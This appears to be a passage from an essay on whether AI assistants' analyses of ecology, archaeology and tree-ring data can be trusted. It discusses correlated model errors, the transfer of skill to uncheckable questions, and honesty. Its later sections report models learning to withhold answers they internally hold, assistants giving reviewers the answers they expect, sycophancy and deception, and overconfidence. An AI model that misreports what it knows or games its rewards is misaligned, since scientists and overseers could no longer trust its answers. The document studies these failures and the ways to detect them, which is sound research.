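| Number of analysts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of analysts can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At r = 0.3, going from 100 runs to 1,000 raises it by less than 0.1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same limit for panels of AI judges.

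Unfortunately, nobody can work out r from the spread of the answers. Suppose 100 assistants estimate how far the meadow bird has declined, and none of them knows that farmers drained some of the meadows. This gives all 100 the same error, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points over many questions of this sort. Each also makes errors of its own, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then

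r = 6.5² ÷ (6.5² + 10²) = 0.30

If better coding cuts the individual errors to 5 points, the spread halves and r rises to 0.63, but the standard deviation of the average's error only falls from 6.6 points to 6.5. A reader who saw only the spread would think the answer had become twice as precise.

### Models that make the same mistakes

To measure r, researchers need questions with known answers, and they have to separate shared errors from shared correct answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling all the questions can make an accurate model's repeated judgements look highly correlated merely because it keeps answering correctly. There seem to be no measurements of r for analyses in archaeology, ecology or paleoclimate, but those from other subjects are fairly consistent.

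Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one collection of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

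Newer models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, then applied the formula for the effective number. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was still useful, since a single model was right only about two times in three. Kohli took the majority view of 100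 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

A simplified case helps to explain why unanimous agreement can be weak evidence. Suppose each assistant answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the odds that five who agree are right are (0.8 ÷ 0.2)⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Now suppose half of the errors have a common source, so that all the assistants are wrong together on one question in ten, and each has an independent one-in-nine chance of error on the rest. The odds that five who agree are right then fall to about 5 to 1, or 83%, which is hardly better than asking one. If 20 agree, they are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, because 20 assistants will seldom all avoid independent errors, whereas the common error affects all of them. Real questions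 vary in difficulty, and 20 assistants may agree simply because a question is easy. But perfect agreement on a hard question about the distant past should make a reader slightly suspicious.

### Reading a narrow spread and a wide one

A narrow spread shows only that the answer doesn't depend much on the choices the analysts made differently. If 100 runs on the bird counts all find a decline of 45% to 50%, the ecologist can stop worrying that one careless run produced the figure by counting blanks as zeros. But she has learned very little about anything the runs all did the same way. She should next list what they had in common and look for a way to test it.

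Gao and Xiao used AI agents to reanalyse ten published management studies. For one study, 91 of 192 valid analyses supported the published conclusion. But 90 of those 91 also found an effect before the supposed cause had happened, so they were probably measuring something else. The ecologist could run the same test with bird counts from before the insecticide went on sale. If the meadows that farmers later sprayed were already losing birds faster than the others, 100 analyses could agree that the insecticide caused the decline when something else did.

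A wide spread is in one respect stronger evidence than agreement, because analysts who give very different values for the same quantity can't all be right, while analysts who agree may all be wrong. When the spread is wide, the margin of error in any single analysis is likely to be too small, since it usually leaves out the effect of choosing another method. This applies even to repeated runs of one assistant. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran 48 combinations of model, prompt and settings ten times each, and found that identical combinations could give substantively different results, which a researcher who runs an assistant only once wouldn't see.

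A question may still have an answer when analysts disagree about it. They may be estimating different things, as with dollars and shares, and the question then needs better wording. They may disagree because of one choice that somebody can investigate. They may also agree on something less precise. All 15 tree-ring groups found the summer of 536 colder than the 1961–1990 average, and a historian who wants to know whether the harvest was at risk may not need to know whether it was one degree colder or three. But the true value may lie outside the whole range of estimates, as it could for 536 if ring widths were a poor guide to temperature that year.

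### Making the analysts more independent

Running the same assistant again is the easiest way to enlarge a group, but runs after the first few add very little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels on products for sale, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, ten judges from one family would be equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, and ten from ten families to about 2.5.

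Some improvements are easy. Assistants should work in separate computing environments, because in trial runs without this separation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied one another's output. The prompt shouldn't reveal which answer the user hopes for. It also makes sense to choose models that make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two votes by the measure Kohli used. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones made the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate. This approach has a limit, since a model that guesses at random makes independent errors but is useless.

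Different models can also produce different analyses. When Gao and Xiao had another company's model repeat their reanalysis of one study, none of its analyses controlled for a trend that was already under way. Of its valid analyses, 46% supported the published result, compared with 10% in the original reanalysis. A person who knows the site or the species could add analyses that no model produces, such as one that leaves out the trees on the dry hills.

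Changing the evidence probably helps more than changing the analyst. Wood density pointed to a fault in the ring widths that averaging the results of 15 expert groups could not have removed. An archaeologist who wants to know when people left the mound village could give one assistant the potsherds, another the radiocarbon dates of burnt seeds, and a third the layers of silt in the canal, without letting any of them see the others' material. If all three arrive at about 2100 BC, their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among 100 runs on the potsherds, because a mistake about pottery styles shouldn't affect the seeds or the silt. It is weaker evidence than it seems if archaeologists originally dated those pottery styles by radiocarbon.

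## Does skill on checkable questions carry over to the others?

An archaeologist studying an abandoned village can compare the dates that AI assistants get from potsherds, seeds and silt, but the same materials may hold little evidence about why the villagers left. If an assistant offers a reason, how much she trusts that reason will depend mostly on the assistant's record on questions with known answers. That record is useful only if the assistant's skill on those questions carries over to questions like this one.

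Skill on checkable questions has to transfer in two ways. It has to transfer from the period or place where researchers tested a method to the one where they use it, for example from temperatures in 1950 to temperatures in 900. It also has to transfer between kinds of question, such as from when a village emptied to why it did. Paleoclimatologists and ecologists have learned a lot about the first kind of transfer from their own statistical models. Evidence on the second comes mainly from experiments with language models in mathematics, programming and statistics.

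### When trees stopped following the thermometer

In 1995 two researchers noticed that trees in Alaska were responding less to temperature than they had earlier in the century. A second group extended the work in 1998 to over 300 tree-ring records from the far north, according to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research. Tree growth had followed measured temperatures closely from 1880 to 1960. Measured temperatures then rose decade after decade, while the temperatures researchers reconstructed from the rings fell. Paleoclimatologists call this the divergence problem.

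In Alaska, year-to-year changes in tree growth and in early summer temperature had a correlation of 0.62 from 1910 to 1969, but only 0.31 from 1970 to 2002, according to *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007). Meanwhile the correlation between growth and summer rainfall rose from slightly negative to between 0.3 and 0.4, so drought may have begun to limit trees that cold had limited before.

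At one site in the Yukon, a straight line fitted to the years before 1965 predicted wider rings than the trees grew from 1965 to 1999. A curve described the trees' growth better. Growth increased with July temperature up to about 12.4 °C and then decreased, and summers since the 1960s had consistently been warmer than that. The table uses invented ring widths with the same optimum temperature to show why good scores did not reveal the problem. The formula, T = 5.85 + 6.12W, is based on only the first four summers.

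| July temperature (°C) | Ring width (mm) | Temperature from the formula (°C) | Used to fit the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 0.55 | 9.2 | Yes |
| 10.4 | 0.80 | 10.7 | Yes |
| 11.4 | 0.95 | 11.7 | Yes |
| 12.4 | 1.00 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 13.4 | 0.95 | 11.7 | No |
| 14.4 | 0.80 | 10.7 | No |

Ring width and temperature correlate at 0.96 over the first four summers, and other summers in that temperature range would fit nearly as well. But a summer of 14.4 °C produces a ring of the same width as one of 10.4 °C, so the formula underestimates its temperature by almost four degrees. Testing the formula on withheld cooler years couldn't have revealed this error, because none of them was warmer than the optimum.

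A harsher test, fitting the formula to the three coolest summers and predicting the fourth, would have hinted at the problem. It gives 11.5 °C instead of 12.4 °C, a 0.9-degree error that is several times larger than the errors on the summers used in the fit. Data from real trees are much noisier, so the hint would have been easy to miss, but withholding the most extreme years is still a better test than withholding random ones.

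The same thing could have happened in the Middle Ages. If some medieval summers were warmer than the optimum, their rings would look like those of cooler summers, and the reconstruction would understate how warm it was. Skeptical Science's *The hockey stick divergence problem* cites a 2004 study in which different groups of trees tracked one another reasonably well from medieval times until the 1960s. This suggests the divergence is recent, but the groups would also have tracked one another if they had all passed their optimum in the same summers.

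Nobody is sure what causes the divergence. Besides drought and excessive warmth, D'Arrigo and colleagues consider later snowmelt, dimmer sunlight, and faults in the statistics or the thermometer records. At the Yukon site, correcting the local thermometer record differently makes the divergence considerably weaker.

Some measurements carried over better than others. In Alaska's Wrangell Mountains, ring width lost much of its connection with temperature after about 1970, but wood density apparently did not. In the mountains of western Canada, researchers avoided the problem by reconstructing daytime maximum temperatures instead of averages. An assistant working in 1965 could have scored well with any of these measurements, and it would have had little basis in those scores for predicting which would stay reliable.

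### The bird in the next county

Ecologists have a similar problem when they apply a model of where a species lives to a new region or decade. Such models often become less accurate because they rely on local patterns.

Suppose the meadow bird nests only on damp ground, and a model has data on altitude but not on soil. In the county where ecologists fit the model, 90 of 100 low meadows are damp, so the model learns to predict nests in low meadows and is right in 90 of them. In the next county, farmers have drained most of the low ground, and only 30 of 100 low meadows are damp. The model predicts nests in all 100 and is right in 30. A test on randomly withheld meadows from the first county would have given a score of about 90%.

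An ecologist can find this out by visiting 50 of the low meadows in the second county, which would give the model's accuracy there to within about 13 percentage points, but she can't run the same check on the meadows as they were in 1995.

Unlike a fitted formula, a language-model assistant has been trained on text about drainage and drought stress, so it might request a soil map or check whether the trees had become too warm. This should help it avoid failures that scientists have already described. But before 1995 little or nothing had been written about the divergence problem, and the next failure of this kind may also be undocumented.

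### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have studied part of the second gap by training language models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. In some results from 2024, models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked more closely. They took the past results of thousands of models on six collections of questions and estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

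chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, but only a 12% chance with one of difficulty 3. Kordi and colleagues sorted each collection of questions into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The models improved most on levels next to the one they were trained on, and less on levels further away. On levels far from the training level, some models did worse than before training.

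The difficulty levels often had little to do with what people find hard. In some collections, a question's school grade or length barely predicted how many models would get it wrong. Archaeologists who choose "easier" training questions by their own sense of difficulty may therefore choose questions that are not easier for models.

Kordi and colleagues trained fairly small models, and only by having them copy correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with most training methods, but not with plain copying. That could explain part of the disagreement. Models were worse at applying a procedure when the same kind of problem came in a different form. An archaeological equivalent might be learning to date layers from tidy tables and then having to date them from an excavator's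 handwritten notes.

All of these hard questions had answer keys, so they test only part of the second gap. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, went further by training a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems and testing it on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Another model compared its replies with reference replies. The share of comparisons it won rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on open-ended requests, with a reward model that predicts people's preferences, raised it to 61.2%. The mathematics therefore produced

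(29.9 − 4.3) ÷ (61.2 − 4.3) = 45%

of the gain from training on the requests themselves. On a second open-ended test the figure was 71%.

So a good deal of skill carried over, but it was skill at writing replies that a judge prefers. The model trained on preferences may also have had an unfair advantage, since it had practised pleasing a similar judge. Neither test shows whether a model that is better at mathematics is more often right about questions that nobody can check.

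### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalisation as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels the training questions, and a stronger model learns from those labels, mistakes included. The researchers also have the right answers, so they can calculate

gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on right answers − teacher)

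If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and a student trained on right answers 80%, the fraction of the gap recovered is 0.75. The early results showed that a student could outperform its teacher, but usually by much less than the full gap.

AI agents have since achieved a much higher figure. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a test of which chat replies people prefer. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, for about $18,000.

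The researchers' methods didn't always work elsewhere. They applied two methods to mathematics and programming. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming. The method that failed relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for programming. A third method, tried on a commercial-scale model, gave an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents never saw the right answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring any number of times. Nobody could give them a score for explanations of why villages emptied. Archaeologists would have to use a method that worked on other questions and hope that their own questions were similar enough.

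### Learning to give the textbook p-value

The closest existing example to training an assistant for scientific data analysis is Fisher-R1, a language model that Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, trained to carry out statistical tests. They generated 8,642 practice tasks with simulated data and 27 statistical methods. The model had to choose a method, write the code, and report a p-value and a conclusion. Apart from a requirement to follow the format, its reward was

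0.9 × exp(−|z reported − z key|) + 0.1 if the conclusion matches

where z is the p-value converted to a scale on which small values are easier to tell apart, with a cap at 5. For example, an answer of 0.04 when the key has 0.02 earns about 0.79. An answer of 0.06 earns 0.58, partly because it leads to the opposite conclusion.

Miao and colleagues then tested the model on 425 tasks with real data from economics, biology and medicine. The table shows the larger version's average success rate on a single attempt.

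| Tasks | What counts as success | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Right conclusion | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Easier | Right conclusion and a similar p-value | 41.4% | 64.2% |
| Harder | Right conclusion | 51.5% | 65.8% |
| Harder | Right conclusion and a similar p-value | 23.7% | 33.0% |

Skill clearly carried over from simulated to real data. Performance was weakest on flawed data, such as data with missing or impossible values. On those tasks the smaller version nearly doubled its success rate by the stricter standard, but only to 23%. This weakness would matter to an ecologist whose bird counts have gaps.

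Miao and colleagues did not measure whether the skill carried over to questions outside the answer key. For the real data, the key came from rerunning the analysis behind a published paper or course notes. Experts audited each task, but if a published analysis of the meadow bird ignored drainage, the answer that earned full marks would ignore it too.

Miao and colleagues could also have counted how often the trained model's conclusions matched the true effects across thousands of simulations, since the simulations fixed those effects in advance. That would have been closer to what a scientist wants to know. The answer key instead followed the result of a correct test on each dataset. In some tasks the true effect was zero, and a correct test at the usual threshold still finds an effect in about 5% of such cases, so the key marks "there is an effect" as right. They had a good reason for this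 choice, because even a perfect analyst can reach the wrong conclusion from one unlucky dataset.

### What agents do with a good measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how much agents can achieve when researchers can measure success. The agents looked for ways to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of small language models. For each fault, they tried to improve scores on three to five tests at once, while the researchers kept another test hidden. The best methods also improved scores on the hidden test for all ten faults and worked on larger models.

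Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Still, being able to try many methods easily is one of the main reasons to use agents.

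It also shows why the success might not extend to questions without a measure. The agents improved by keeping what scored well, which they can't do without a score. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise. They also found that improving the score on a single test didn't produce a method that worked more widely. A developer with only one proxy measure for "explains the past correctly" should therefore expect trouble, but several dissimilar measures might work better.

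One of the ten faults was answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. Developers can measure this fault on questions with known answers, and a habit of admitting ignorance would be very useful on questions without them. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests from working scientists, suggests that such habits are partly separate from ability. The share of assessments noting that a model had claimed too much ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% across models. Two models with nearly the same overall score had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%. An assistant that doesn't overstate what its files contain could still be wrong about the villagers, but its readers would be better able to judge.

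### When only one answer can be checked

Some questions can be checked in only one direction. If an assistant reviewing a report claims to have found an error, an ecologist can look at the line in question, but she can't confirm an answer that the report is sound without checking everything herself. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what a model learns from rewards based on such one-sided checks.

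In one of their experiments, a model judged whether short computer programs were correct. It always received b points for answering "correct", and r points for answering "buggy" if it also gave an input on which the program failed. If it finds such an input with probability p when it tries, looking for a bug pays better on average only when

p × r > b

With p = 0.6 and b = 1, the reward r for a confirmed bug has to be more than 1.67 points. Below that threshold, models usually learned to call nearly every program correct, although some avoided this by getting better at finding bugs quickly enough. When p × r was three times b, models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

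In a related logic task, a simple probe of the model's internal activity could still pick out the right answer after the model had stopped giving it. The model still contained the answer but had learned not to report it. So even if a model's skill carries over to questions about the distant past, its answers to them may not be honest.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One assistant might always give its own best guess, while another gives the answer that its reviewers would believe. If developers train both on questions that the reviewers always judge correctly, the assistants answer identically and earn the same reward. But when asked about the year 900, the first might report that the trees grew on dry ground and can't settle the temperature, while the second reports the warm century that the reviewers would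 accept.

Friedl and colleagues show that perfect feedback in training can't guarantee an assistant that reports the truth if reviewers make mistakes outside training and the training doesn't favour one sort of capable assistant over another. Scoring the assistant against a simulated past instead of using reviewers doesn't remove the problem, because it could learn to report what the climate model would have produced rather than what really happened. Predictable reviewer mistakes during training make the result worse, because an assistant that imitates the reviewers, including their mistakes, then scores best.

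The proof rules out a guarantee but does not show that honest assistants are unlikely. Real training methods may well favour one assistant over the other. Giving one's best guess might be simpler than working out what a reviewer would think. But a language model is trained on so much human opinion that it may easily predict what a reviewer would think. Only experiments can show which tendency is stronger, and they need questions that the reviewers get wrong and somebody else can answer correctly.

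### A test that needs its own answer

Training on dates has the same circularity as every substitute task. Developers have to score an assistant's explanations to find out whether the training improves them, but if they could do that, they could train on explanations directly and wouldn't need the dates.

Good performance on tasks such as essay writing doesn't show that skill carries over to questions that can't readily be checked, because people can judge essays and developers can train on their judgements, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Fast progress in computing and mathematics doesn't show this either. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) attributes that progress partly to how easy results in those fields are to validate, and warns against treating it as evidence of general scientific ability.

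Developers can get around part of the problem by testing an assistant on questions that experts can judge but its overseers can't. For example, students could train an assistant to assess tree-ring sites, using only their own verdicts as the reward. Botanists who know the sites would then score the assistant on questions that the students usually get wrong. If its answers match the botanists' answers, it has learned more than the students could teach it. If it repeats the students' mistakes, it has probably learned to predict their verdicts. The botanists must keep their answers out of the training, and the result applies directly only to questions that some expert can answer.

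Another way is to ask the same kind of question about places where the answer survives. Some medieval villages left court and tax records that indicate why people moved away. Archaeologists could choose villages whose records the assistant hasn't read, give it the excavation results, ask why each village emptied, and compare its answers with the records. They would then have to judge whether its skill carries over from medieval villages to much older ones, instead of from "when" questions to "why" questions. Archaeologists know how to think about differences between periods.

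Ecologists could do something similar by spraying insecticide on a random half of a group of meadows. Because the choice was random, they would get a good estimate of the insecticide's effect there. They would then test whether an assistant could reach the same estimate from nearby meadows where farmers had decided what to spray.

Answers that arrive later can also help test a model, if its predictions are specific. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares models' forecasts with the papers researchers went on to publish, and finds that models with broader forecasts tended to score higher. "The main canal was out of use by 2150 BC" is a better test than "Excavation will reveal changes in water use", which is likely to come true at almost any site.

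### Results that should change people's minds

With any of these methods, developers could train one copy of an assistant on checkable questions, leave another as it was, and calculate

carry-over = gain on the target questions ÷ gain on the training questions

Suppose training raises a model's score on questions about dates from 50% to 80%, and its score on why medieval villages emptied from 50% to 65%. The carry-over is 15 ÷ 30, or one half. If the trained and untrained copies are each tested on 200 villages, the 15-point gain has a margin of about 10 points either way, so a handful of well-documented villages would be too few to measure it.

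If the figure stays well above zero across many pairs of tasks, including pairs on which the overseers are often wrong, people who doubt that skill carries over should doubt it less. Researchers would have a stronger case if they could predict the figure for a new pair before seeing the scores, since they would need that ability for questions about the year 900.

Supporters should lose confidence if carry-over falls towards zero as the questions become less alike, as it did for the models that Kordi and colleagues trained. They should worry more if the assistant's accuracy falls while its stated confidence stays the same. For example, an assistant might be right about 80% of the dates and 50% of the reasons, but claim to be 80% sure of both.
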